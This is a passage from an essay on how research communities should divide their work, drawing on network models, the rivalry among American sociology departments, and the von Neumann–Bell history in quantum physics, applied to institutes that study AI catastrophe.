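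The ring could be much slower than the complete network. With 100 agents and B at 50.1%, agents in the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Agents in the ring found it in every run, a gain of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a month, the complete network would take less than two years and the ring about 165.

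Sparse links help when researchers are few, data are scarce, and the two options being compared are almost equally good. The study of AI catastrophe seems to meet at least the first two conditions, which might favour keeping institutes apart, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which model settings match a real community. Withholding data is also an odd remedy when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers could still read everything but keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or demand more evidence before dropping it.

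The ranking of networks can also reverse. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a similar model in which agents often try the option they think is worse, and in that model the complete network does better. Well-connected networks also do better when some agents are only trying to persuade the others of their own view. This is a concern for proposals that safety researchers communicate less, since AI companies have a commercial interest in what the field concludes.

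Later studies suggest that the best network depends on the task and on how members learn from one another. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports that, in experiments with AI agents, sparse links help with tasks that need independent search, and dense links help with tasks that need members to pool information. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) describes tests that used the same agents, first answers and tasks, and changed only who could talk to whom. Fully connected and hierarchical groups improved most. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, reports that a network that spreads information quickly works best when members follow the majority, and does worse when they rush to copy the top performer.

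Timing may matter as much as density. In a model of animals searching for food, *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) found that groups did best when they began in separate clusters that merged as information built up.

The institutes search for ways to make advanced AI safe, and they also estimate the chance of catastrophe. In the search, there is a case for letting teams pursue different ideas without constantly adjusting to one another. Estimating the chance of catastrophe mostly means pooling evidence, so the institutes have little reason to keep their evidence separate once each has formed its own first estimate.

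### Practical ways to keep variety

Limiting communication between scientists for long periods would be hard, and it would undermine the norm that academics share their findings. A short separation is easier to arrange. Before the Event Horizon Telescope project released its picture of a black hole, four teams worked on the image in isolation, each with a different method, and then compared results. Their images matched, which was better evidence that the image was accurate because no team had seen the others' images. Institutes could do the same with a forecast or a test of a dangerous capability, though this would delay sharing by a few weeks.

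Over longer periods, funders have the most influence. They can give most of their money to the approaches that look best and reserve a smaller share for unlikely ones. Long grants suit laboratories that can't easily change direction, and extra rewards can compensate researchers for taking on work that will probably fail. Where experts disagree about what is promising, a funder can reject the clearly weak proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. These methods only work if somebody knows what everyone is doing and funders don't all favour the same approaches. Companies also follow their own priorities, and in the United States businesses pay for about 72% of research and development.

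Rules on what companies must publish could also help. In simulations where one group reads everybody's results but publishes none of its own, that group finds the truth more often than the others. The others explore widely for longer because they lack its data, and it benefits from what they find. DeepMind and OpenAI control publication more tightly than outside institutes do, and may gain in this way at those institutes' expense.

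Research groups can keep pursuing different approaches after the variety has stopped being useful, and some people benefit when they do. The tobacco industry paid for research into asbestos to make the link between smoking and lung disease look less certain. A company that wanted to delay AI regulation could fund sceptical research for the same reason, even if the researchers were sincere.

Some disagreements persist because researchers want different things from their work. *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) models this case. In the model, each research approach is a string of yes-or-no design choices. Agents change one choice at a time, keep the change if they prefer the result, and learn about approaches from one another. The model's new feature is that two agents can score the same approach differently without either being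 wrong.

Such communities gained most when agents shared everything they had tried, including approaches they thought worthless, because an approach one agent rejected was sometimes what another needed. Under certain conditions, agents in a community with moderately diverse standards ended up more satisfied than agents who all shared one standard. This applies to part of the AI field. A researcher who studies how societies become fragile may have no use for a finding that would help someone design a safer machine, and if she leaves it out of her report, nobody else can use it.

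The model measures success by how well each agent's approach meets that agent's own standards. This makes sense for research programmes, but it can't justify conflicting probability estimates for the same catastrophe, since at most one can be correct.

### Where the models stop fitting AI catastrophe

All these models assume feedback that researchers on AI catastrophe mostly lack. Each of the doctors gets 1,000 results every round, and Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer. The models fit smaller questions much better, such as whether a monitoring tool detects an AI model that is deceiving its users. Institutes can test that repeatedly and compare results. The dispute is over whether such results carry over to far more capable systems, and evidence on that may never arrive or may arrive too late.

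The doctors' model also leaves out shared errors. All misleading results in the model are due to chance, so more trials will correct them as long as somebody keeps testing.

A second assumption is that the options are set in advance and never change, which Weisberg lists among the limits of the network models. In AI safety, researchers have had to invent the options as they went, and the systems they study have changed too. MIRI went from foundational mathematics to campaigning for a halt to AI development, and neither was a recognized option in 2000. In this respect, the models may understate the benefit of having many institutes, because they leave out the possibility that one of them will think of a new option.

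Then there is time. These models mostly judge a community by where it ends up, but governments and companies will decide what to do about AI whether or not the institutes have agreed. At first sight, urgency favours putting everyone on the leading theory, because it raises u₁ in Kitcher's inequality. But he assumed that a community united behind the false theory loses only as much as one united behind the true theory gains. If it loses L instead, dividing is better when

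p·u₂ > q₁·u₁ − q₂·L

In the earlier case, where the theories stood at 80% and 20%, the community did best to unite, but it should divide if L is more than 2.75 times u₁. A mistake that ends in catastrophe could easily do that much harm. The inequality still assumes that a divided community loses nothing while its dispute is unsettled, which is doubtful if companies keep building more powerful systems.

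## The rival sociology departments of Chicago and Harvard

American sociology is a well-documented case of competition between research groups. The University of Chicago led the discipline from the 1890s until the 1930s, when Harvard and Columbia began to overtake it. The three departments trained their own students, promoted their own methods, and competed for jobs, grants and influence over journals. The models of chemists and doctors include none of these activities. Enough time has passed to see some of what all three departments missed.

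### Three departments with different aims

Chicago had the first major sociology department and, from the 1890s, the most important journal, the *American Journal of Sociology* (Calhoun and Duster, *The Visions and Divisions of Sociology*, 2005). In the 1920s Robert Park, a former newspaper reporter, and his colleague Ernest Burgess sent students out to study Chicago itself. Lutters and Ackerman (1996) list urban decay, crime, race relations and the family among the department's subjects.

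Columbia had the second major department. After the Second World War, the theorist Robert Merton and the survey researcher Paul Lazarsfeld led it and set out to combine theory with large, well-funded studies. Harvard founded its department only in 1931, under the Russian émigré Pitirim Sorokin. Balon (2011), in *O samotné myšlence jednotné sociologie*, mentions resistance from Harvard's historians, economists and psychologists as one possible reason for the delay.

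Balon also cites a comparison by the historian of sociology Charles Camic, which shows how differently the departments saw their task.

| Department | What it hoped to find | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | The factors that make up social reality, and the forms and laws of group life | Theory built up from many kinds of evidence, especially case studies |
| Columbia | Laws about the effects of people's sense of being alike | Historical comparison and, above all, statistics |
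| Harvard | Laws about the shared values in people's actions | Observation guided by a conceptual scheme |

A Chicago study of a street gang and a Harvard theory of shared values usually wouldn't test each other, so both could be right or both could be wrong. Because the departments mostly weren't estimating the same thing, the earlier arithmetic about averaging estimates doesn't apply to them.

### Who controlled the journal

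The American Sociological Society, founded in 1905, at first had no journal of its own and adopted the University of Chicago's as its official journal. Rhoades (1981), in *A History of the American Sociological Association 1905-1980*, reports that the University of Chicago Press also carried the Society's debt without charging interest. The discipline's national body therefore depended on one university for its journal and credit.

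In 1931 a group of the Society's members, including Sorokin of Harvard and Robert MacIver of Columbia, complained that discussion of practical social problems was smothering sociology as a science. The group, whose spokesman was Maurice Parmelee, demanded that new voting members be professional sociologists and that the Society take control of its official journal.

A committee reported in 1932 that the Society could not yet support its own journal. It added that the Society already had the right to name a majority of the Chicago journal's advisory editors and should use that right. The Chicago editor, Ellsworth Faris, then offered to let members choose among several journals as part of their dues. In August 1934 another committee found that the Society could publish an equally good journal six times a year for what it was paying Chicago. The first issue of the *American Sociological Review*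 appeared in February 1936. Its editor, Frank Hankins, had belonged to Parmelee's group.

In *The Founding of the American Sociological Review*, Lengermann (1979) used previously unexamined archives and concluded that the leaders of this apparent revolt against Chicago were what she calls "association" men, who objected to several elitist trends in the profession, and that the Depression had put everyone under practical strain. Historians had usually described it as a revolt by other departments. Rhoades's figures show some of that strain. The Society's membership fell from 1,567 in 1931 to 996 in 1937, its debt peaked in 1932, and Chicago's press eventually asked for 5% interest.

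*The History of Sociology as Discipline and Profession* (Niebrugge-Brantley, 2020) describes the battles of the 1930s as less about ideas than about the organisation that decided where sociologists could present their work and have it reviewed. Parmelee's plan to restrict voting membership fits awkwardly with a revolt against elitism, so the people who wanted a new journal probably had more than one reason.

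The new journal was useful because it gave sociologists a second set of editors, so a paper rejected by one journal could still be published in the other. But it didn't represent a new theory or method. Counting journals in 1936 would have given the wrong number of schools of thought in sociology, and counting institutes has the same problem. A new institute may exist because its founders disagreed with their old colleagues about the evidence, or because they disagreed about money and control.

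### Harvard's attempt at a general theory

In 1946 the Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons joined social anthropologists and social and clinical psychologists to form a Department of Social Relations. They hoped to develop one theory of human action for all their disciplines, and in 1951 they published a joint statement of it, *Toward a General Theory of Action*. Parsons treated society as a system whose parts ideally work for the good of the whole.

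Edward Tiryakian arrived at Harvard as a graduate student in 1952. In an interview published as *Remembering Talcott Parsons and Pitirim Sorokin* (Tiryakian, 2013), he describes a seminar in which Parsons taught theory, Florence Kluckhohn taught anthropological fieldwork, and Samuel Stouffer taught statistics. Parsons sat at the head of a long table with the most advanced students on his right, and visitors sat along the wall. Outside class, an inner circle met with Parsons for hours at a time to extend the theory. Tiryakian went to a couple of these sessions and eventually decided that he had to be his own person.

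Tiryakian also watched two rivals, Sorokin and Parsons, within the Harvard department. Sorokin had attracted the best students of the early 1930s, including Merton, but by the end of the decade they had gone over to Parsons. Tiryakian thinks they did so because Parsons would ask students what they were working on and then look for a place for it in his framework. "But you could not teach Sorokin anything," Tiryakian says, because Sorokin already knew everything.

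The more receptive of the two men seems to have done better in the competition for students. But a framework broad enough to fit every student's topic may also fit every result, including results that should count against it. This account also comes from one man's memories, almost sixty years later, of a teacher he admired.

Some of the sharpest criticism of Parsons came from C. Wright Mills, a Columbia sociologist who was also at odds with his own department's leaders. In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), he mocked both Parsons's kind of "grand theory" and the "abstracted empiricism" of survey researchers. As Calhoun and Duster explain, Mills thought the opposition between these rival camps hid how little critical attention either paid to public problems.

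Harvard's sociologists left Social Relations in 1970 to form their own department, and the rest of it broke up in 1972, when the anthropologists and psychologists went back to their own disciplines. The three groups had shared a department for a quarter of a century without agreeing on a common theory.

### Whether schools help a discipline

Tiryakian later developed his own theory of schools, arguing in *The Significance of Schools in the Development of Sociology* (1979) that they drive a discipline forward. A school in this sense is a close group of researchers who share an approach, usually formed around a leader and a place. The leader supplies a striking idea, and the followers develop it, teach it and publish it together, which scattered individuals would find much harder.

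Diana Crane took a less favourable view of schools in *Invisible Colleges* (1972). She thought a school's members tend to accept their leader's ideas uncritically and disregard outside criticism. She contrasted schools with invisible colleges, informal networks of researchers in different institutions who exchange work and ideas. Someone in such a network still has colleagues, students and other contacts who don't share its assumptions.

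These positions are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Kitcher's laboratory head could move a whole team to a neglected method, and the team would need some loyalty to keep going while the results are poor. Crane worries about what happens later, when the evidence shows that the team should stop. A school can therefore be good at producing diversity but fail to keep it transient.

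The dispute also assumes that one can tell what counts as a school, but Chicago, the standard example, is a doubtful one. In *The Chicago School, So-called*, Becker draws on his years as a student there after the Second World War and on a distinction from Samuel Gilmore's research on composers. A school of thought consists of people whose work critics consider similar, whether or not they have ever met. A school of activity consists of people who work together, for example to put on a concert series, even if they disagree strongly about music.

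According to Becker, Chicago was a school of activity. Its faculty was more varied than in the legend, which holds that they shared a theory of how people interact and a method of going out to watch them. William Ogburn, for example, was perhaps the leading advocate of statistics in the history of the discipline. Louis Wirth, whom Park had taught, used to say that he could find no idea or style of work that he shared with his colleagues. Herbert Blumer thought that Everett Hughes had a second-rate mind, and Hughes despised Blumer for not doing research. Wirth and Hughes nonetheless ran a joint study of Chicago's schools, which paid for Becker's fieldwork, though Becker never discussed that work with Wirth.

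Even *Street Corner Society*, the model Chicago study, drew on work from outside Chicago. William Foote Whyte took his doctorate at Chicago, but the little graduate work he had done was at Harvard, and the anthropologists who influenced the book had no connection with Park's tradition. Wirth was unhappy with Whyte's work.

Lee Harvey came to a similar view in *Myths of the Chicago School of Sociology* (1987), which disputes the claim that Chicago's sociologists did only fieldwork and neglected theory. Later writers had partly constructed the idea of a Chicago school, as they had with the Copenhagen interpretation in physics.

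Becker was Hughes's student, and he ends by naming Hughes as the true heir of the Chicago tradition because Hughes was sceptical of every method. Becker has some stake in portraying Chicago as eclectic, but the evidence supports him. Balon cites a count by Jennifer Platt, another historian of sociology, of dissertations by Chicago students between 1946 and 1962. About half used only quantitative methods, as did about two-thirds of the faculty's articles.

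Beard and Torres suspected that the study of AI risk had more institutes than distinct outlooks. Chicago was the opposite case, in which one name covered several incompatible approaches. According to Becker, this happened because American departments had to teach every sociology course students needed, and so had to hire people of different persuasions. French sociologists worked in small research groups whose well-known leaders competed to make their own theories dominant, and those groups came much closer to being schools of thought.

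### What the rivalry produced

The clearest result of the rivalry was a wider range of methods. Fieldwork, large surveys and general theory each had a department that was strong in it, and a student who disliked one could go to another. The methods also spread between departments. The National Opinion Research Center, a survey organisation, moved to Chicago, and in the 1950s Chicago hired several Columbia graduates, including Peter Rossi and James Coleman. A department that hires its rival's students has to pay attention to its rival's work, so this doesn't look like fragmentation.

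The two departments rarely answered the same question. Medical education is the best candidate for an exception, since both camps studied it at almost the same time. Merton and his Columbia colleagues published *The Student Physician* in 1957, and Becker and Hughes, with two colleagues, published *Boys in White* in 1961. Calhoun and Duster point out that the titles alone show the contrast in styles. The Columbia group relied heavily on questionnaires and asked how students take on the values and outlook of a doctor. The Chicago group spent long periods with students at the University of Kansas and concluded that they were mostly learning how to get through medical school.

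Both findings could be correct. They could also conflict, if the same student seemed to be becoming a doctor when answering a questionnaire but seemed to be working out what the examiners wanted when observed in the hospital. To find out, someone would have had to use both methods on the same students. The two teams studied different medical schools, so a reader can't tell whether the contrast came from the method, the question or the place. The two studies were more useful than duplicates because each covered something the other left out, but neither replicated the other.

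Sociologists tried to settle some disputes directly and had little success. In 1937 the Society set up a committee to agree on the discipline's basic concepts, but its final report in 1943 showed that new ideas had not displaced the old ones. In 1944 George Lundberg, who wanted sociologists to study only questions they could answer by measurement, announced that the dispute over statistics was finished and that the next generation would not face it. Blumer had already objected that defining a concept by how one measures it can discard the most important part of its meaning. No experiment could have settled their disagreement, because it was about what a sociological answer should look like.

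### Two shared failures in the study of race

Rival departments ought to catch one another's omissions. Historians and sociologists have accused American sociology of two serious ones, both concerning race.

The first is its neglect of W. E. B. Du Bois. In 1899 Du Bois published *The Philadelphia Negro*, based on a door-to-door survey of a Black district. He then directed a long series of studies at Atlanta University, a Black institution with very little money. In *The Scholar Denied* (2015), Aldon Morris argues that Du Bois built the first scientific school of sociology in the United States, before Chicago's, and that white sociologists pushed it aside. Park is prominent in this account, partly because he had worked for Booker T. Washington, Du Bois's political opponent.

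Older sources support the general charge but contain less evidence about who was to blame. According to *Race Contacts and the Social Structure*, when American sociologists first studied Black people, they treated them as a "social problem". Edward Ross thought that white people had a duty to civilisation to prevent Black people from overwhelming it by their numbers. Charles Cooley of Michigan was an exception, since he analysed race relations in the South as a caste system. An essay in New Politics describes Du Bois and the Marxist sociologist Oliver Cox as marginal figures who could criticise the discipline but not direct it. The essay advocates their approach, so it is better evidence of a grievance than of how widely other sociologists read them.

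In Kitcher's model, competition for credit should have drawn ambitious researchers to this neglected work, and Harvard had even given Du Bois his doctorate. But credit comes from other researchers, and if they place no value on a line of work, nobody earns credit by taking it up, however promising it is. Adding another department with the same prejudices does not change this.

The second alleged failure concerns the civil rights movement. Hughes gave his presidential address to the American Sociological Association in Los Angeles on 28 August 1963 (Becker and Thorne, 1983), the day of the March on Washington. In the address, published in Spanish as *Relaciones raciales e imaginación sociológica* (Hughes, 2012), he asked why social scientists, and sociologists in particular, had not foreseen the explosion of collective action by Black Americans.

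Sociologists already had a theory that allowed for it. Hughes quoted a passage from Park and Burgess's 1921 textbook about settlements between hostile groups. During a settlement the conflict is hidden but still possible, and the settlement can fail when conditions change. Conditions had changed a great deal by then, as Black Americans had moved from the country to the cities until they were more urban than other Americans, and their occupations had probably changed more than anyone else's. Hughes suggested that sociologists had kept so closely to small hypotheses and small sets of facts that they no longer considered unlikely combinations of events.

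According to James McKee's *Sociology and the Race Problem* (1993), the deeper problem was that sociologists assumed race relations would improve slowly as white attitudes softened, and did not expect Black Americans to force the change themselves. Thomas Pettigrew had made a related criticism in 1964, described in New Politics, that the usual approach put more weight on reducing white people's prejudice than on improving Black people's lives. A researcher who spends years measuring white opinion will learn little about what Black churches and colleges are organising.

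The failure was not universal. The encyclopedia article *Sociology* reports that several studies of the rural South in the 1930s, including John Dollard's *Caste and Class in a Southern Town* (1937), found no sign that the system was about to break. Park, the most famous figure at Chicago, and a number of Black sociologists challenged this picture. Dollard's judgement was also right for its time, because the mass movement was still almost twenty years away, and the charge is stronger against the sociologists of the 1950s.

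The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, an outsider, did somewhat better. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, deliberately chose a foreigner to direct a large study of race in America. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), Myrdal wrote that there was more reason to expect fundamental change than at any time since Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. He was not fully independent of American sociologists, since he drew heavily on their work, and he put more faith in the conscience of white Americans than events justified. But he had much the same evidence as the sociologists and was more ready to expect a break with the past.

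Sociologists knew about segregation. Rhoades records that the Society cancelled a meeting in St. Louis in 1946 because the hotel refused to register Black guests. But sociologists misjudged who would act against segregation, and how soon. Had they paid more attention to Du Bois and his successors, they would have had more reason to expect organised protest, so the two failures should not be counted as separate evidence that competition fails.

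### A national crisis that few sociologists studied

Race is a difficult test, because prejudice could have misled sociologists however many departments they had. But sociologists also neglected the Great Depression. Charles Camic, in an essay that Niebrugge-Brantley introduces, compared the programmes of the sociologists' and economists' annual meetings. The economists met two months after the stock market crashed in October 1929 and already had whole sessions on unemployment and industrial instability. No paper title in the sociologists' programme that year referred to the Depression, and later programmes were not much better. By Camic's count, sociologists published only about half a dozen empirical studies of the Depression and the New Deal before 1937.

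Sociologists also lost influence. In December 1938 the federal government employed more than 5,000 economists, while sociologists held roughly 100 federal posts in the whole decade. Many complained, but few responded by studying the crisis.

Camic blames specialisation. Economists arranged their meetings by topic, often taken from the headlines, while sociologists arranged theirs by subfield, such as the family, religion or education. Researchers in each subfield kept to their own agenda. One sociologist of the time described a kind of gentlemen's agreement that left economic subjects to economists. Rural sociologists, who had long worked with agricultural economists, did study the Depression and find government work.

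Conference paper titles are weak evidence, and Camic concedes that they leave out sociologists at the margins, including those at Black colleges. But the case shows a risk that Kitcher's model leaves out. In that model, researchers divide their effort between two methods for answering one question. If they divide up the questions instead, a problem that spans all of them may get very little attention, even if every group is productive and none is hostile to the others.

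### How far the comparison with AI institutes goes

The rivalry between Chicago and Harvard is one case from one discipline in one country, and it is famous partly because its quarrels were so visible. We can't test whether American sociology would have done worse with a single department. Several of the main accounts also come from students of the people they describe.

The AI institutes resemble these departments in some ways. Sociology relied on a few large donors, notably the Rockefeller and Ford foundations, which helped establish survey research. Its researchers moved between rival centres, and its leaders attracted devoted followers.

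The differences mostly make the institutes more likely to become schools of thought. Chicago had to teach the whole of sociology, so it kept Ogburn, Blumer and Hughes on one faculty although they disagreed about almost everything. A small institute funded by donations has no such duty. It can choose to hire only people who share its approach, and a donor who likes that approach may prefer this. In this respect it is closer to the French research groups that Becker describes. University-based institutes such as CHAI fall in between, because their researchers have colleagues and students elsewhere in the university who may disagree with them, but an independent nonprofit would have to seek out disagreement deliberately.

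Sociologists also had a long time to discover their mistakes. They learned from the civil rights movement what they had missed, and Hughes could ask the whole profession why they had missed it. Researchers who study AI catastrophe can't count on a similar event to reveal their mistakes.

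## The Copenhagen interpretation and its critics

Physicists can settle many disputes by experiment, which the sociologists of Chicago and Harvard seldom could. Yet most physicists accepted a faulty argument about quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms, for about thirty years after a critic published the correction. Part of the dispute eventually led to famous experiments, but some questions remain open after a century.

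### One set of equations, several accounts of the world

In quantum mechanics, physicists describe an electron with a mathematical expression called the wavefunction and use it to calculate how likely a detector is to find the electron in a given place. They agree on these calculations but disagree about what the electron is doing before it reaches the detector.

Generations of students learned the Copenhagen interpretation, named after the city where Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg worked. Loewer (1998), in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, sets out the ideas usually associated with it. The wavefunction completely describes an electron, so an electron with a definite speed has no definite position. When someone measures its position, the wavefunction "collapses" and the electron takes up one position by pure chance. Loewer complains that this leaves unclear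 which events count as measurements.

Critics suspected that the chance only reflected ignorance. Perhaps each electron has properties that the wavefunction leaves out, called hidden variables, which fix the result in advance, much as the way a coin leaves the hand fixes how it will land. Einstein once suggested something like this. Defenders of the Copenhagen view replied that mathematics had ruled out hidden variables.

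### A proof that few people checked

The mathematician John von Neumann published the proof they had in mind in 1932. A simple case shows the reasoning. Electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives either +1 or −1 in suitable units. Take a direction x, a direction y at right angles to it, and the diagonal d halfway between them. An experimenter can't measure all three at once on the same electron, but for any batch of electrons that physicists can prepare, quantum mechanics predicts that

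average(x) + average(y) = √2 × average(d)

Von Neumann assumed that this kind of rule would also hold for a batch of electrons with identical hidden variables. In such a batch every electron would give the same result, so each average would be +1 or −1. The left side would then be −2, 0 or 2, and the right side about 1.41 or −1.41. The two sides can never be equal, so hidden variables seemed impossible.

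But the rule only has to hold for the batches physicists can prepare, and these could mix electrons with different hidden variables. Suppose every electron in a batch would give +1 along x, half would give +1 along y, and about 85% would give +1 along d. The average results along x, y and d are then 1, 0 and about 0.71, so the rule holds for the batch even though it fails for every electron in it.

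Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, made this objection in 1935. In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) quote her remark that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She saw that if some new feature picked out a subset of the electrons, the averages in that subset need not add up. By assuming that they did, von Neumann assumed that no such feature existed, which he had set out to prove.

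Hardly anyone noticed Hermann's objection, which was in small print in a short section of a long essay, published in the journal of a school of philosophers. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), almost everyone in the field accepted von Neumann's proof because of his eminence. Physicists often cited it but seldom went through it in detail.

In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables, in which every particle always has a position and a wave guides its motion. Louis de Broglie had proposed a similar idea in 1927 but gave it up after Wolfgang Pauli criticised it. Bohm's theory refuted the claim that hidden-variable theories were impossible, and Bohm wrote that von Neumann had agreed it was consistent. But it made the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, and Pauli dismissed it as "artificial metaphysics".

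Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, describes how the Irish physicist John Bell came to the problem. Bohm's papers convinced Bell that von Neumann's proof must contain a mistake. Von Neumann's book had no English edition, so a German-speaking colleague told Bell what was in it. In 1953 Bell offered his supervisor a talk on either the foundations of quantum theory or particle accelerators. The supervisor chose accelerators, and Bell dropped quantum foundations for ten years. He returned to them after meeting Josef Jauch, who was trying to strengthen von Neumann's proof. In a paper published in 1966, Bell identified the same faulty assumption as Hermann, whose work he did not know.

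Hermann found the error in von Neumann's proof three years after it was published. It took 20 years for a counterexample to appear and 34 for Bell to explain the mistake in a form that physicists noticed. Having physics departments all over the world gave little protection against the error because the physicists in them trusted the same proof.

Some philosophers think this history is unfair to von Neumann. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann never ruled out hidden variables in general. On this reading, the rule about averages only defines what it means to add quantities that nobody can measure together. He also reads the proof as showing that a hidden-variable theory must break the usual link between physical quantities and the mathematics that represents them. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already provide a way to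 define such sums, so the rule is a real assumption that can be false. Even if Dieks is right, physicists misunderstood the proof and used it to dismiss theories it did not exclude.

### How Bell made the dispute testable

In Bohm's theory, what an experimenter does to one particle can instantly affect another far away. This odd feature is called non-locality. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory would need it. His answer, now called Bell's theorem, is easiest to follow in a version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

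A source sends out pairs of particles in opposite directions. An experimenter on the left measures one particle with her instrument in position A or A′, and another on the right uses B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1. Suppose each particle carries a fixed answer for either position, and the choice made on one side can't affect the answer on the other. If the letters also stand for these answers, then for every pair

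AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. For well-chosen positions, quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, so an experiment could show whether local hidden variables were possible.

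Physicists were slow to see this. Freire found that before 1969 only three papers had cited Bell's theorem. Bell wrote one of them, and the other two missed the point. Neither Bohm nor de Broglie, who had the most to gain from it, took it up at first. In July 1969 physicists met in Cambridge to discuss alternatives to quantum theory, and none of them cited Bell's work.

In 1966 Bohm and Jeffrey Bub proposed a theory whose predictions differed from those of quantum mechanics for roughly a ten-trillionth of a second after a measurement. In the first experiment designed to test a hidden-variable theory, Costas Papaliolios of Harvard measured light at shorter intervals than that and found no such difference. Bohm replied that the figure was only a guess. Papaliolios gave him credit for naming one, since otherwise "you could always hide behind a suitably short relaxation time".

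Shimony and Clauser independently realised that Bell's theorem could be tested with pairs of photons (particles of light). Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley had already done almost the right experiment in 1967, but they had set their filters only at 0° and 90°, where quantum mechanics and local hidden variables give the same prediction. The predictions differ most at 22.5° and 67.5°.

Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the improved experiment at Berkeley and reported in 1972 that the results agreed with quantum mechanics. Clauser had hoped the theory would fail, while Shimony had put the odds in its favour at a million to one. At Harvard, Holt and his supervisor Francis Pipkin got the opposite result. They looked for an error and couldn't find one, but still did not believe their data, partly because quantum mechanics had succeeded so often. They circulated the result but never published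 it, and they did not repeat the experiment.

Two more experiments in 1976 broke the tie in favor of quantum mechanics. Clauser repeated the Harvard experiment with slightly different equipment and got results that supported the theory. Edward Fry and Randall Thompson in Texas did too, using a new kind of laser that let them collect enough data in 80 minutes, where the earlier experiments had needed about 200 hours. Clauser and Shimony suspected that strained glass had spoiled the Harvard measurements, but nobody established the cause. Holt and Pipkin's caution was justified, but if their result had been correct, the same caution could have kept a major discovery hidden. Clauser's results are more convincing because he had hoped for the opposite outcome.

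In Paris, Alain Aspect and his colleagues published three further tests in 1981 and 1982. One gave a value of 2.697 ± 0.015, far above the limit of 2 and close to the quantum prediction of 2.70. In another, they switched the settings while the photons were in flight, to stop the two instruments from influencing each other by any ordinary signal.

The experiments counted against local hidden variables but did not rule out Bohm's non-local theory. They also disappointed many of the people who had worked to make them happen. *"Philosophysics" at the University of Vienna* (2021) points out that most of the physicists who revived the subject were realists, who wanted a theory of what exists whether or not anyone measures it. The field then largely merged with research on quantum information, where the leading Vienna group favours an updated Copenhagen view.

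### What dissent cost

Freire calls these physicists "quantum dissidents". In *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022) he names eleven, including Bohm, Bell, Clauser, Shimony and Aspect, along with Hugh Everett, who proposed that every possible result of a measurement happens in a different world. In his collective biography, he finds little common ground among them except the conviction that the foundations of quantum mechanics were worth studying. Clauser distrusted the Copenhagen interpretation, while Aspect had no philosophical objection to it. Freire thinks their differences helped them, because they did not have to defend a single rival theory.

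Some of their careers suffered badly. Clauser applied for university posts after his 1972 experiment and did not get one. By Clauser's account, his former adviser wrote to employers that such experiments were "junk science". One head of department asked a colleague whether Clauser's work was "real physics". When Fry first applied for a grant, the reviewers did not object to his physics but thought the project a waste of money. He got further when he presented the test of Bell's theorem as one of several uses for a new technique.

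*The Quantum Dissidents* (Seth, 2016), a review of Freire's book of the same name, recounts the case of Klaus Tausk, who circulated a paper critical of the Copenhagen view in 1966. Tausk's adviser stayed away from his thesis examination, the examiners almost failed him, and his career faltered. However, someone to whom Tausk had sent the paper used it as the basis for a critique published in 1968, and later reviewed Freire's book in *How can it be like that?* (2023).

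The dissidents who did well usually had some protection. Bell worked on particle physics and accelerators at CERN and studied the foundations of quantum mechanics on the side. Shimony had doctorates in philosophy and physics and held a joint post in both. When Aspect came to discuss his planned experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job. Aspect did, so he could risk spending years on the project.

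However, when another writer asked several of the experimenters whether the work had harmed their careers, each said no. Holt met little interest at Harvard but no hostility, and Clauser was looking for work when jobs in American physics were scarce. Freire's sample consists of people who became visible in a field that eventually succeeded. Physicists who gave up early would not be in it, so it may understate how much dissent harmed careers. It also can't be used to estimate how often dissidents are right, because it leaves out those whose subjects came to nothing.

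### How Copenhagen lost its monopoly

According to Seth, Bohm and Everett failed to weaken the hold of the Copenhagen physicists. That took someone with the authority of Eugene Wigner of Princeton, who won a Nobel Prize in 1963. Wigner argued that physicists had not solved the measurement problem and suggested that the observer's mind might play a part in measurement. Bohr's ally Léon Rosenfeld championed three Italian physicists who explained measurement by what happens inside the apparatus. The two sides attacked each other in print, and physicists began to speak of a Princeton school and a Copenhagen school as two versions of orthodoxy.

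Wigner also protected younger people. He wrote in a letter quoted by Freire that he was less worried about himself than about those whose future careers such attacks might hurt. In Tiryakian's theory a school needs a leader, and Wigner partly filled that role, although many of the dissidents did not share his views. Everett's doctoral thesis was published in 1957 only after its treatment of Copenhagen as one interpretation among several was cut. Opinion had moved far enough by 1973 that Holt's doctoral thesis opened by listing Copenhagen alongside three other interpretations.

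There may never have been a single Copenhagen view for critics to overthrow. Seth reports that Heisenberg introduced the term "Copenhagen interpretation" around 1955 and that Rosenfeld disliked it because it implied that there were alternatives. Some historians argue that Heisenberg and others largely constructed the unified view in the 1950s, in response to Bohm and other critics, and then attributed it to the 1920s. Its supposed defenders disagreed about a great deal. Max Born accepted that determinism might return. Paul Dirac later thought it likely, or at least quite possible, that Einstein would prove right. Einstein, meanwhile, rejected Bohm's theory as "too cheap".

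If these historians are right, the monopoly was over what physicists thought was worth working on. Many had private doubts, but few acted on them. A survey in 1955 might have found plenty of variety in physicists' opinions, even though there would have been very little in their active research projects.

### Whether Bohm's theory could have won

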